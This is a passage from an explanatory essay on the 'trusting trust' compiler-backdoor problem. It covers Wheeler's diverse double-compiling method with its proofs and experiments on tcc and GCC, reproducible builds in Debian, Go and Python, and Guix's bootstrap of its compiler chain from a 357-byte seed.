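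This rules out a method that is right about every possible program, but an attacker only needs to recognise the next few versions of one compiler, whose developers are not trying to disguise it. So Shah thinks, in *On Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust"*, that a close match is probably good enough in practice. Defenders face the same theoretical limit. Skrimstad notes in a University of Oslo thesis that no general method can decide whether source code and compiled code are equivalent. People can still settle particular cases, as the aerospace engineers did.

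Wheeler uses the term *fragility* for the attack's tendency to break. A trigger may fail to fire after the source changes, or fire in the wrong program and draw attention. The payload may also stop working. For example, if the inserted code used a variable that developers had since renamed, the compiler could report an error about a name that appeared nowhere in the source. The corruption must also avoid noticeably changing the compiler's size, speed or output. Thompson's code made his compiler about 20% larger, but the same number of bytes would barely increase the size of a modern compiler.

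Some of Schneier's readers thought these difficulties made the threat much less serious than its reputation suggested. One, "Jonathan", thought it reasonable to assume that a corrupted compiler could recognise only compilers very similar to itself. Schneier assumed that developers would update the source without completely rewriting it, which seems true of a typical release for most established compilers.

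Wheeler replies that an attacker can use many narrow triggers, so that some still work when others fail. If the corruption causes a fault, programmers may mistake it for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it. The backdoors may also let the attacker return to the developers' computers and install new triggers.

The last of these replies is the strongest. Suppose an attacker uses ten triggers, any one of which can keep the corruption going, and each independently has a 50% chance of surviving a year of source changes. The chance that all ten fail in the first year is about 1 in 1,000. If nobody replaces the failed triggers, the chance that any still works after ten years is about 1%. If the attacker replaces them every year, the corruption has about a 99% chance of lasting the decade. These figures are invented, and a major rewrite could disable many triggers at once, but the example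 shows why continued access matters more than a large number of triggers.

An unattended attack on a compiler under active development is therefore unlikely to last for decades. A government or another patient organisation could plausibly maintain one for much longer, although it would risk discovery each time it returned. A shorter attack can still do damage, because programs built during a few months of corruption may remain in use for years after the compiler is clean. Skrimstad, like Cox, built a self-replicating attack against the Go compiler, but neither demonstration shows how long the corruption would survive.

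### What a passed check is worth

When reviewers, testers and scanners find nothing wrong with a compiler, each result is evidence that the compiler is clean only if a corrupted one would have been less likely to pass the same check.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a compiler is corrupted in the way m\* is. If the compiler passes the bootstrap test, the chance is still 1 in 100, because m\* and a clean compiler would both pass. Repeating the test won't change it. If the compiler also passed a check that exposes nine out of ten such corrupted compilers and never fails a clean one, the chance would fall to about 1 in 1,000. To expose this attack, a check must rely on some evidence that the suspect compiler could not have influenced.

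## Diverse double-compiling: procedure, proof and experiments

*Diverse double-compiling* (DDC) uses a second compiler to rebuild a suspect compiler from source without running the suspect compiler. The tester then compares the result with the suspect executable, bit for bit. If they match and a few assumptions hold, the suspect executable corresponds to its source code.

Henry Spencer proposed the idea in 1998 in a few sentences on a mailing list, inspired by a 1970 exercise for finding accidental compiler defects. According to Wheeler, he never pursued it and eventually forgot about it. Steve Draper had suggested in 1984 that passing a compiler's source through a second compiler could filter out a backdoor, and Lawrence Lee described most of the DDC procedure in 2000, but neither pointed out that the rebuilt compiler could be identical to the original.

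An exact match makes the method much more useful, because an outsider can check a compiler after its release and users can keep the copy they have. Without one, users have to replace their compiler with the rebuilt one or show that two different executables behave alike, which no general method can do.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), first presented at a conference in 2005, named the method, worked it out in detail and tested it on a small compiler. The paper covered only compilers that had compiled themselves. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation removed this restriction and added formal proofs and tests on a malicious compiler and on GCC.

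### The procedure

Let A be the compiler under test and sA its supposed source code. The *parent compiler* is the compiler that supposedly produced A, and sP is the parent's source code. T is the *trusted compiler*, a second compiler that the tester has reason to rely on for this check. As before, c(s, x) stands for the executable that compiler x produces from source s. The tester compiles twice:

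```
stage1 = c(sP, T)
stage2 = c(sA, stage1)
```

The tester then compares stage2 with A.

Suppose that version 6 of a compiler built version 7, and a tester wants to check version 7. The tester compiles the source of version 6 with T, uses the resulting executable to compile the source of version 7, and compares the output with the version 7 executable that the developers released. These steps repeat the build history that the developers claim, but start from a different compiler.

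Many compilers are their own parents. Their developers compile the new source, compile it again with the resulting executable, and release the second one. The parent's source, sP, is then the same as the compiler's source, sA.

Wheeler recommends first repeating the original build with the original tools to see whether it reproduces A. This serves as a control, because if the tester can't reproduce A even with the original tools, a mismatch in DDC is weak evidence that A is corrupted. The repeated build cannot itself expose a corrupted compiler, for the same reason that the compiler bootstrap test cannot.

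### Why the results can match

DDC may seem to require two different compilers to turn the same source into the same bytes. Wheeler lists this first among the misconceptions he has had trouble correcting. Two compilers would almost never do so with a program as large as a compiler, and DDC does not ask them to. T produces only stage1, which the tester does not compare with anything. (A typo in the 2005 paper did include stage1 among the files that should be identical.)

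If two C compilers translate the same program for printing the sum 2+2, the two executables will almost certainly differ, but both must print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another executable. If T and some other compiler both translate sP correctly, they produce two different executables of the parent compiler. Those executables should produce the same output when given the same input, sA, and DDC compares the two outputs.

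The two compilers can target different processors. In an example from Wheeler's 2005 paper, A runs on an Intel-type processor and generates code for it, while T generates code for the Motorola 68000 family. Stage1 therefore runs only on the Motorola processor, but it generates Intel-type code because its source describes a compiler for Intel-type processors. Its output, stage2, can match A exactly even though T never generated any Intel-type code.

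DDC works only if the parent compiler's behaviour does not depend on anything that its programming language leaves open. Wheeler gives the example of a C program that reads a whole number, adds one and prints the result. The C standard guarantees only 16 bits for such a number, so any two correct executables must print 6 when the user types 5, but they may disagree when the user types 2,147,483,648. DDC requires the parent compiler to give a definite result for only one input, sA.

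### Clean and corrupted compilers

The self-hosting compiler discussed earlier has clean source s, a clean executable m and a corrupted executable m\*. Each executable reproduces itself when it compiles s, so c(s, m) = m and c(s, m\*) = m\*. The compiler is its own parent, so the tester uses s in both stages.

If everything is clean, the file under test is m:

```
stage1 = c(s, T)         other bytes than m, same behaviour
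stage2 = c(s, stage1) = c(s, m) = m
```

The two files match.

Now suppose the file under test is m\* and T is clean. The tester never runs m\*, unlike in the bootstrap test, where m\* produced the evidence about itself. The result is therefore still m, and the mismatch between m and m\* exposes the corruption.

In the third case, the trusted compiler is a corrupted one, T\*, which recognises s and inserts the same corruption:

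```
stage1 = c(s, T*)        other bytes than m*, same behaviour
stage2 = c(s, stage1) = c(s, m*) = m*
```

The files match, and the corrupted compiler passes. For this to happen, T\* must recognise the source of a different compiler and build a stage1 that reproduces m\* bit for bit. If T\* inserts a different backdoor that survives into stage2, stage2 will not match m\*, and the tester will see that something is wrong.

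A corrupted T\* can also cause a mismatch when the compiler under test is clean, so the tester cannot tell from a mismatch alone which compiler is at fault.

In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox describes a slightly different comparison from Wheeler's. He calls the suspect compiler 1 and the second compiler 2. Compiling the source with each gives compilers 1.1 and 2.1, and compiling it again with 2.1 gives 2.1.1. Cox compares 1.1 with 2.1.1, whereas Wheeler compares 1 with 2.1.1. Cox points out that the tester doesn't need to know in advance which compiler to suspect. If the results match, they are either both clean or both backdoored in the same way.

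The difference matters if a backdoor does not reproduce itself. If compiler 1 corrupts `login` but compiles its own source correctly, then 1.1 is clean and matches 2.1.1, although compiler 1 still contains the backdoor. Wheeler's comparison would expose this. Cox claims only that a match shows compiler 1 inserts no backdoor when it compiles itself, which is correct provided compiler 2 is clean. He then says that people can go back to using compiler 1, which is safe if compiler 1 is identical to 1.1. Otherwise they should use 1.1.

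### Three proofs

The 2005 paper justified DDC informally. For the dissertation, Wheeler wrote the argument in first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements built from words such as "and", "not", "if" and "all". He used the program Prover9 to find the proofs and Ivy to check every step. He used a third program to confirm that the assumptions of each proof are consistent, because anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions.

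The first proof shows that if stage2 is identical to A, then A corresponds to sA. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, the slides for his thesis defence, counts 5 assumptions and 19 steps. Two of the assumptions simply define stage1 and stage2. Another states that when a compiler translates a source accurately, the result corresponds to that source. The remaining two are claims about the actual compilers:

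- T translates sP accurately.
- sP describes a compiler that, if translated accurately, will itself translate sA accurately.

Therefore, stage1 translates sA accurately, so stage2 corresponds to sA. If A is identical to stage2, A also corresponds to sA.

The argument is simple and depends mostly on the claim about T. To translate sP accurately, T must support every language feature that sP uses, including non-standard ones, and must not insert anything of its own. No formal proof about DDC can establish that a particular compiler meets these conditions.

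The converse does not hold. A correct executable with unused bytes added to the end still corresponds to its source but no longer matches stage2. So the first proof does not rule out that uncorrupted compilers would routinely fail the test.

The second proof, with 9 assumptions and 30 steps, rules this out by showing that stage2 and A must be identical under benign conditions. Apart from definitions, it assumes that:

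- T translates sP accurately.
- The parent compiler's executable corresponds to sP.
- The developers really did produce A by compiling sA with the parent compiler.
- The compiler that sP describes is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA.

If the files differ, at least one of these assumptions is false. A corrupted parent compiler would violate the second, and replacing A after the build would violate the third. The tester has to investigate to find out which failed.

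The third proof, with 3 assumptions and 10 steps, covers the usual case, where an earlier compiler, the grandparent, built the parent. If the grandparent translated sP accurately, the parent corresponds to sP, which is the second assumption in the list above. Wheeler kept this proof separate because a parent compiler may have no parent of its own, for example, if somebody translated its source into machine code by hand.

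Only the second proof uses determinism, so a parent compiler that makes random choices can cause a false alarm but not a false pass. GCC sometimes uses random numbers, though users can fix the seed to get the same sequence each time. Some Java compilers order part of their output by memory addresses, which change from run to run. Other compilers may record the time of compilation. Developers usually try to control such effects because they make a compiler hard to test. T doesn't have to be deterministic, as long as it translates sP accurately.

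The proof also assumes that the tester has the real A and the right source code, and that the program comparing the files works correctly. An attacker can't defeat a valid proof, so Wheeler considers how an attacker might make one of its assumptions false. The attacker could swap the files during the check, give the tester a clean compiler while users run a corrupted one, or corrupt T. Testers can make the first two much harder by working on an isolated computer and by copying A from its disc without using the suspect system.

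### Choosing a compiler to rely on

In DDC, "trusted" has a narrower meaning than it usually has in computer security. Wheeler calls T trusted if there is justified confidence that it contains no trigger or payload that would affect the result of this check. T may have many bugs, or even backdoors aimed at other programs, as long as none affects the translation of sP.

A formal proof of T and of the computer it runs on could justify this confidence, but such proofs are difficult for compilers used in industry. A tester could also apply DDC to T, but that would require another trusted compiler, and the tester would eventually have to trust one that had not been checked this way. Wheeler's more practical suggestion is to choose a T that differs from A in as many relevant ways as possible.

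Most obviously, T should come from different developers and share no code with A or its parent. Ideally, neither of those compilers ever compiled any version of T, even the earliest, because a corrupted A might have planted code in T that recognises A's source.

Using a compiler much older than A can also help, because an attacker could hardly have put a trigger for A into it before A existed. But the tester has to be sure that nobody has altered the old copy since, so Wheeler recommends protected original media, or several copies that different people have kept. A compiler newer than A gives weaker evidence because whoever subverted it could have studied A. An older version of A is also a weak choice, since both versions may descend from the same corrupted executable.

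Using a different operating system and processor protects against corruption outside the compiler, such as in a library or an assembler. It also stops payloads that work on only one type of machine. An emulator, which imitates another computer in software, gives part of this benefit. Wheeler advises running nothing else on the machine during the check and giving it little or no network access.

Finally, the tester can alter the text of sP before compiling it without changing what the program does, for instance by renaming variables or reordering statements whose order doesn't matter. A trigger that matches exact text, as Thompson's did, will then no longer fire. In principle the tester could even use the original compiler for the first stage, provided the changes disabled every trigger in it.

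The tester can also write T or use a compiler that only a small group has seen. Writing T is less work than writing an ordinary compiler because T has to compile only one program and can be extremely slow.

Simply replacing A with T would only move the trust from one compiler to the other, which is what critics say DDC does. DDC instead keeps both compilers and uses T to check A. To escape detection, an attacker has to corrupt both in matching ways, and the tester can choose T after the attack has taken place. If the tester repeats the check with several trusted compilers, a corrupted A passes every time only if all of them contain the matching corruption.

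This answers the objection well, but a tester who passes A must still assume that at least one of the trusted compilers was clean. That assumption is much easier to justify than assuming that one particular compiler was clean.

### Two compilers can share a fault

Other uses of diversity in software have disappointed engineers. In *N-version programming*, several teams write programs to the same specification, and a system runs them all and accepts the majority answer. The method assumes that separate teams make independent mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by running independently written programs on a million inputs, which represented about twenty years of operation. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent, probably because some parts of a specification are hard for everyone.

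Jeff Offutt, a member of Wheeler's doctoral committee, asked how DDC differed from this. Wheeler gave two main reasons why the Knight and Leveson study's result does not undermine DDC.

DDC differs from N-version programming in two ways. First, Knight and Leveson studied mistakes by people who were trying to meet the same specification, while DDC is meant to detect a compiler that somebody has deliberately built to do something else. Self-reproducing code that selectively corrupts other programs takes skill to write, so two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same code by accident. Second, an N-version system must give correct answers for every input it may receive, while DDC depends on how the compilers handle one pair of sources, sP and sA.

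Wheeler accepts that DDC would still miss an error in one case, when both compilers accidentally mistranslate these sources in the same way. He thinks this is rare because mature compilers have to pass large test suites, which usually include compiling themselves. He also points out that DDC is meant to find deliberate attacks rather than every bug.

His reply deals well with accidental faults, but deliberate corruption can affect several compilers at once if they have a common ancestor. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that A has a 1 in 100 chance of being corrupted. If it is, suppose T has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the matching corruption. After a pass, the chance that A is corrupted falls to about 1 in 100,000. A second pass with another trusted compiler would reduce it to about 1 in 100 million if the two trusted compilers were independent, but might add almost nothing if the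 same executable once built both. These figures are invented, but they show why a tester should look into the ancestry of the trusted compilers before counting how many agree.

### The Tiny C Compiler

Nobody had publicly demonstrated DDC before 2005. In a 2004 discussion on the GCC mailing list, one participant guessed that everyone was hoping somebody else would do it.

For the first test, Wheeler chose Fabrice Bellard's Tiny C Compiler (tcc), which was small, fast and open source. He built tcc 0.9.20 with GCC, then worked up through version 0.9.21 to 0.9.22, the compiler under test. Because GCC was also the trusted compiler, both sides of the comparison descended from it. The experiment was therefore a trial of the procedure rather than strong evidence about tcc.

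The compiler has two parts, a main program and a library of routines that it sometimes copies into its output, so each stage took two compilations. The library's usual file format records the time of compilation, so Wheeler compared the files from the previous step, which have no timestamp.

The compiler reproduced itself correctly, but the first DDC result did not match. After much work, Wheeler found two causes, neither malicious.

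The first was a bug in how tcc converted numbers. Intel-type processors can store a small constant in one byte instead of four. To decide whether a constant fits, tcc's source converts it to a signed one-byte number and checks whether its value has changed. For example, −36 is FFFFFFDC in hexadecimal when stored in four bytes, and DC when cut to one. The program should restore the leading Fs before comparing the two, so that they are equal and the short form is safe.

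When tcc compiled this check, it left out the step that restores the Fs. The resulting executable wrongly treated −36 as too large for one byte and used six-byte instructions where three-byte ones would do. The copy of tcc compiled with GCC used the short instructions. Both forms do the same thing, so the programs that tcc compiled still worked. The bug was already on Bellard's list of known problems, but Wheeler found the entry only after tracing the fault himself.

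The self-compiled tcc was a corrupted executable in the strict sense, because it did not do what its source specified. It also reproduced itself exactly, as a compiler with the wrong number for `\v` would. Recompiling it with itself did not reveal the bug, but DDC did.

The second cause was uninitialised memory. For one kind of high-precision number, tcc set aside twelve bytes but used only ten, leaving the last two unset. When storing a zero, one copy of tcc wrote twelve zero bytes and the other wrote eleven zero bytes followed by C9. Programs ignore the last two bytes, but the difference still showed up in a bit-for-bit comparison.

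Wheeler changed tcc's source to avoid both problems, and then the main program and the library matched exactly. To cover the original tcc 0.9.22, he treated his modified version as if it were an earlier release. He inspected the few lines that differed, found no trigger or payload in them, and used the verified compiler to build the original.

In this experiment, a harmless bug and two meaningless bytes were enough to make the comparison fail. This sensitivity is reassuring for someone worried about missing a backdoor, but it also means that testers should expect innocent mismatches and allow time to explain them.

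### A malicious compiler and GCC

The tcc test did not include an attack. Daniel Menascé, who co-directed Wheeler's dissertation, asked him to try DDC on a malicious compiler. Wheeler used the pair of small Lisp compilers he had converted from Goerigk's work. The trusted compiler was GNU CLISP, an existing Common Lisp implementation.

Wheeler ran both stages on the correct source code. The result was identical to the clean compiler and different from the corrupted one. The differences he listed included code in the corrupted compiler that checked whether the input was a login program and, if so, inserted something extra. No ordinary compiler has a reason to do that, so the comparison detected the attack and showed which code to examine.

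These compilers are tiny, and a list of differences between two versions of an industrial compiler would be much harder to read. But DDC can detect the differences without anyone having to understand them.

To test the method on a large compiler, Wheeler turned to GCC. He first tried to check the copy that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution. After many failed attempts, he concluded that the Fedora project had not recorded everything needed to rebuild exactly the same executable. Some of the software the build depended on was not part of the distribution.

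He therefore made his own compiler to test. According to Wheeler's slides, he used the GCC in Fedora 9 to build GCC 3.0.4's C compiler, then used the result to compile it again. For the trusted compiler he chose Intel's icc, a completely separate product.

Wheeler had to correct three problems before the files from the two GCC builds matched bit for bit. GCC stored the name of its installation directory in its executable, so both builds had to use the same name. Its build instructions also used an old `tail` option whose meaning had changed (`tail` is a standard tool that prints the end of a file). The hardest problem to trace was that GCC's build process did not rebuild a supporting library, libiberty, when it rebuilt the rest.

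The GCC result shows that DDC can work on a compiler of industrial size, even with a trusted compiler from another company. It does not show that the copies of GCC on people's computers in 2009 were clean, since Wheeler tested an executable that he had made for the purpose. He also did not check the assembler and the linker, which turn GCC's output into a finished program. If both builds had used the same corrupted assembler, it could have altered both results in the same way. A tester can check these tools too, and in principle the whole operating system, by treating them as part of the compiler under test, but must then rebuild all of them from source.

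Others later applied DDC to the C compiler of GNU Mes, which Wheeler believes was its first publicly acknowledged use outside his own experiments.

### After a match

A match shows that the executable corresponds to the source code, not that the source code is harmless. If the compiler's source openly includes code that inserts a backdoor into `login`, an executable that does so will pass. For the same reason, DDC would not normally have revealed the telemetry calls that Visual Studio added to programs. Somebody still has to read the source of the compiler and its parent. If the two are similar, a reviewer can read one in full and then only the differences.

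A DDC match for one release does not protect later ones. An attacker can add a self-reproducing backdoor to the source of one release and delete it from the source of the next, which Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack. Testers would miss it if they verified the release before the backdoor was added and then read only the source of the release after it was deleted. Wheeler's remedy is to repeat DDC for every release, or at least often enough to limit how long such an attack can last.

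The definition of correspondence also assumes that the processor works. A tester can reduce the risk from a corrupted processor by running DDC on processors from different makers, but can't conclude from a match that any one of them is sound. Wheeler thinks that people could apply DDC to chips as well if they could check whether two chips are equal. This is harder than comparing two files, because it might take an electron microscope or a detailed X-ray, and researchers have designed malicious circuits as small as a single gate, the basic unit of a digital circuit. The law is also an obstacle, because firms that license parts of a chip's design often forbid the manufacturer to learn what those parts contain.

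Given these limits, the word "fully" in the dissertation's title looks like an exaggeration. Wheeler says he needed to distinguish the dissertation from the 2005 paper, and that "fully" fit because the new version covers every compiler, whether or not it compiled itself. He had also been troubled by the lack of a practical, independent check against the attack, and he argues that DDC supplies one. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the title does not mean that the attack is now impossible, since it still works on anyone whose compiler nobody has checked.

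Most users would never have to run the check themselves. An organisation with access to the source could do it and publish a *cryptographic hash* of the executable, a short code that in practice identifies one file. Users could compare this with the hash of their own copy. Even a company that keeps its source secret could let a few outside testers run the check. But the testers need a second compiler for the same language, which is hard to find if only one company makes one or if patents prevent others from making one. They also need a complete record of how the developers built the original, and Wheeler's experience with Fedora suggests that even the developers may not have it.

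## Reproducible builds and compilers built from a small seed

Wheeler could not check Fedora's copy of GCC because the project had not recorded everything he needed to rebuild it. Many projects now keep such records and arrange their builds so that outsiders can repeat them exactly. A build is *reproducible* if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the finished files. The developers or distributors decide which features of the environment matter and which files have to match, as Levsen (2026) notes in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about the Linux distribution Debian.

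### Why two builds of the same source differ

A build often copies details of its surroundings into the finished program. Take this line of C:

```
puts("Built on " __DATE__ " from " __FILE__);
```

The compiler replaces `__DATE__` with the current date and `__FILE__` with the name of the source file, including its directory if the build supplies one. If `login.c` uses both macros, and Anna compiles `/home/anna/login.c` on Monday while Ben compiles `/home/ben/login.c` on Tuesday, their executables will differ even though the source is the same and neither has tampered with anything.

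Levsen lists timestamps as the most common cause of differences between builds, followed by build directory paths. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* adds the user's name. The time zone can also cause differences, and Reproducible Builds (2026), a monthly report from the project that coordinates this work, records a case involving the font editor FontForge.

The order of the work can also vary between builds. If a build tool joins compiled files in the order the disc lists them, another computer may list them differently, and the same code will end up in different places. Reproducible Builds (2025) describes a subtler case in samurai, a program that runs build steps. Samurai used memory addresses, which can change from one run to the next, to decide part of the order.

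Most of these problems are easy to fix once found. Developers can sort the list of files, leave out directory names, and take the date from the latest change to the source instead of from the clock. The Reproducible Builds project maintains two tools for finding the problems. Disorderfs deliberately makes a file system's behavior less predictable, and diffoscope locates the differences between two finished files.

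### How rebuilding exposes a tampered server

Most people install executables that a distribution's servers have compiled. Suppose an attacker breaks into such a server and adds a backdoor to `login` during the build, without changing the published source. Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, calls replacing the executables this way the least visible attack on an open-source project's supply chain. The distribution's digital signature doesn't help, because it shows who published a file, not how they made it.

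If an outsider rebuilds `login` from the published source, the resulting clean executable does not match the one from the server. To avoid a mismatch, the attacker would have to break into the computers of everyone who repeats the build. Wheeler recommends this comparison as a defense against attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, in which intruders subverted the build process.

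Reproducible builds help only if somebody rebuilds the software and compares the binaries, and this comparison can't reveal a backdoor in the source. As Levsen says, insecure software that builds reproducibly is still insecure.

### Who rebuilds Debian

When one of Debian's servers builds a package, it also writes a `.buildinfo` file that records the build environment. Since late 2024, a service called reproduce.debian.net has used these files to recreate the original environments from archived packages, rebuild the source and compare the results with the files that Debian distributes.

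By May 2026, according to Levsen, the service could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary Intel and AMD computers in *forky*, Debian's next release, but had failed on 512 source packages. It could reproduce 98.3% of the packages that run on any type of processor. For security updates to *trixie*, the release before it, the service reproduced a smaller share of the Intel and AMD packages, 82.7%, though only 15 source packages had failed.

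Debian's older test gives different numbers because it builds each package under deliberately varied conditions, which exposes weaknesses in the build instructions. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds listed 95.4% of forky's packages for Intel and AMD computers as reproducible under this test, 3.3% as not reproducible and 0.9% as failing to build. Repeating the official build under its recorded conditions is easier, but it matters more to users because it shows whether anyone else can reproduce the executables users install.

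In May 2026, Debian also began to enforce the standard. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". The team's software now blocks new packages that the service cannot reproduce from entering *testing*, the collection that becomes the next release. It also blocks an update if the package was reproducible before and no longer is. Packages that were already failing may stay for now. In a follow-up message, Gevers explained how maintainers can ask for an exception.

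The rule about updates is particularly useful for security because if an attacker tampers with the build of a package that used to be reproducible, the package will fail the check and be blocked before it reaches testing. An attacker would do better to target one of the last few per cent of packages, which have never been reproducible, because another mismatch there would surprise nobody. These packages therefore matter more than their number suggests.

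Very few people rebuild packages to check them. Levsen counted five or six installations of the rebuilding software for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He urged his audience to set up more, asking, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" A single careless or dishonest rebuilder could report a match that never happened. Levsen listed comparing rebuilders' results through public logs as future work.

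Reproducibility in other software collections depends heavily on the people who maintain them. SUSE, which sells a Linux system to businesses, made reproducibility an official goal for version 16 of its server product. In July 2025, one of its developers counted 9 of 3,319 source packages with significant problems and 7 more with fixes on the way (Reproducible Builds, 2025).

Packages on Python's public index are much less reproducible. Reproducible Builds summarises a study by Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases. Only 15.4% of the packages rebuilt by one automatic tool, and 19.1% of those rebuilt by another, were identical to the published files. The researchers then wrote a program that removes differences its rules define as harmless, after which 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source counted as equivalent. This makes rebuilding far more useful for Python,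 but unlike an exact comparison, it requires users to rely on the program's rules.

A reproducible build can also stop being reproducible. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once reproduced exactly. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% of the total still reproduced exactly. Most of the failures came from missing dependencies, which are other software the build needs, that were no longer available. Anyone who hopes to check a compiler years later will need copies of the tools as well as the source.

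### A compiler that every rebuilder shares

Suppose Debian's C compiler is m\*, the corrupted compiler from the earlier example. The official server produces c(login, m\*), which contains a backdoor. A rebuilder follows the `.buildinfo` file, installs the same compiler and also produces c(login, m\*), so the files match. A hundred more rebuilders would get the same result.

Rebuilding the compiler doesn't help either, because m\* reproduces itself. Matching results from different rebuilders are therefore good evidence that nobody tampered with the build server, but not that the compiler they all used is free of a backdoor.

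*The Design of a Self-Compiling C Transpiler Targeting POSIX Shell* (Huberdeau, Hamel and colleagues, 2024) argues that a complete defence must also cover the compilers. Reproducible builds are still a necessary first step, because diverse double-compiling (DDC) checks whether two compiler binaries match exactly.

### Go's chain of compilers

The Go language is an example of rebuilding that does address a shared compiler. If a program needs a newer version of Go than the user has, the `go` command automatically downloads and runs the newer compiler and its supporting tools. This would give anyone who broke into Google's servers an easy way to deliver malicious code.

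Google responded by making every Go toolchain reproducible, starting with Go 1.21 in 2023. The finished archive is the same whatever the operating system, directory or time of the build. Google also publishes a cryptographic hash of each archive in an append-only public log. The `go` command checks every download against the log, so an attacker targeting a single victim would have to publish the malicious file's hash there. Go (2026) reports the results of Google's own daily rebuilds.

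Someone who suspects Google can't rely on Google's own report. agwa.name's *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes a check by a developer outside Google who had helped write Debian's reproducibility tools. His service, Source Spotter, monitors the log, downloads the source of each new release, builds it and compares the hashes. By 29 October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 sets of tools released since Go 1.21.0, for every processor and operating system.

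To build Go 1.21, he needed an earlier Go compiler, and he did not want to accept one from Google. He started with the source of Go 1.4.3, the last generation to be written in C, and worked upwards:

```
C compiler -> Go 1.4.3 -> Go 1.17.13 -> Go 1.20.14 -> Go 1.21
```

He did this on Debian and Amazon Linux, and with two C compilers, GCC and Clang. Every build produced exactly the same Go 1.20.14, which also matched Google's published files.

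This is effectively diverse double-compiling. A self-reproducing backdoor in Google's Go compiler would have caused a mismatch unless both C compilers had carried a matching one. The developer considers a compiler backdoor "vanishingly unlikely", and that seems right. The two C compilers are not fully independent, since programmers used GCC to build early versions of Clang, but an attacker would have had to make both recognise the source of Go 1.4.3 and insert a backdoor that survived three more generations of Go.

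Cox had argued that a binary-only backdoor cannot hide in Go because nobody has to build the compiler with itself. His argument holds only for people who start their builds from Go 1.4, and few do. From Go 1.24 onwards, Source Spotter starts from published tools it has already reproduced, so its later results depend on the original build chain.

Source Spotter's comparison has two smaller gaps. Google signs the macOS versions with a private key, so an outsider can't reproduce the signatures, and Source Spotter uses code that Google wrote to remove them before comparing. Source Spotter's developer at first admitted that he did not know whether this step could also remove a backdoor, but he later studied the format and became confident that it could not. Google could also, in principle, send Source Spotter clean source that nobody else receives. To guard against this, the developer publishes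 the hash of all the source code he builds.

### From 357 bytes to GCC

A chain like Go's still begins with a large C compiler whose executable nobody has read. Another group of programmers tries to make this starting point, the bootstrap seed, small enough to read.

The best-known result comes from Guix, a package manager and Linux distribution from the GNU project. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, an announcement from 2023, describes how more than 22,000 packages now descend from a program of 357 bytes. That program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes, ignoring any comments. Its own source is in the same notation, and a typical line looks like this:

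```
58 # POP_EAX ; Get the number of arguments
```

The processor executes only the 58. A programmer who knows the processor's instructions can check all 357 bytes against the commented source by hand, which is impractical for an ordinary compiler.

Each program in the chain then builds a slightly more capable one from source:

| Program | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns hexadecimal digits into bytes |
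| hex1 and hex2 | Let programmers label places in the code and refer to them by name |
| M0 | Accepts names for instructions instead of numbers |
| cc_x86 | Compiles a small part of the C language |
| M2-Planet | Compiles a somewhat larger part of C |
| GNU Mes | Runs programs in the language Scheme, including a C compiler called MesCC |
| Tiny C Compiler | Compiles enough C to build old versions of the GNU tools |
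| GCC 2.95.3 | Begins a series of GCC versions that leads to 4.9.4 |

M2-Planet compiles only a tiny subset of C, and writing a full C compiler in that subset would be hard. The developers therefore used it only to write Mes, a Scheme interpreter of about 5,000 lines. They wrote the C compiler, MesCC, in Scheme, which makes the job much easier.

The chain has to include old software because new software requires too many other tools to build. GCC has needed a C++ compiler since version 4.8, released in 2013, and the most common C library for Linux has needed Python since 2018. GCC 2.95.3 needs only C, but it doesn't support recent types of processor, so the 2023 chain worked only on Intel-type machines. To extend the chain to RISC-V, a newer processor design, the developers had to add RISC-V support to a version of GCC from before the switch to C++.

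The Guix announcement calls the trusting-trust attack only a symptom of an incomplete or missing bootstrap. This is partly right, because a backdoor that exists only in compiler executables cannot survive if nobody uses those executables. But people then have to review the source of every program in the chain, including old versions of GCC that nobody maintains. A backdoor in the source of M2-Planet would reach every program built later in the chain.

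### What still lies underneath

The 357-byte figure also leaves out some of the software used in the build. In 2023, Guix still used a prebuilt executable of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, to start each step and run the build scripts. The executable is about 25 MiB, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. It handles the files that pass between steps, so a corrupted copy could change them even though Guile isn't a compiler here. The developers hoped to move most of its work to programs that run on Mes.

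Every step of the build runs on the Linux kernel, and the announcement left open how to build the kernel itself from a small seed. A related project, live-bootstrap, has since gone further by starting from the same kind of hexadecimal seed without the Guile driver. It can also start without Linux, on a tiny kernel whose source is also hexadecimal. The build uses that kernel until it can compile a small Unix-like kernel, and then it compiles Linux.

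Programmers must still trust the processor and the firmware that starts it, as they must with diverse double-compiling. Anyone who reads the 357-byte seed must also trust the tool that displays it, because a corrupted tool could show the wrong bytes. But the seed is small enough that the inspection is easy to repeat on several unrelated machines.

Before hex0, Guix's seed had to include a prebuilt Mes executable. Programmers from several projects checked Mes by diverse double-compiling. They built it on Guix, Nix and Debian, using a different major version of GCC on each, and got an identical Mes C compiler every time. They later repeated this with the Tiny C Compiler, although Wheeler found the details of that run sketchy.

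Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it added only limited confidence. The three main builds all used GCC, and the three distributions share other components, including the Linux kernel and the C library. A corruption that entered GCC long ago could have reached all three versions. A copy of Mes built from hex0 would make a better comparison, because no version of GCC comes before it in the build chain.

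### Starting from a shell

A *shell* is the program that carries out the commands people type into a Unix terminal. It can also run scripts, which are text files of commands. Almost every Unix-like system has a shell, and several groups have written shells that follow a common standard called POSIX. *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026), a master's thesis from the Université de Montréal, uses the shell in place of a seed.

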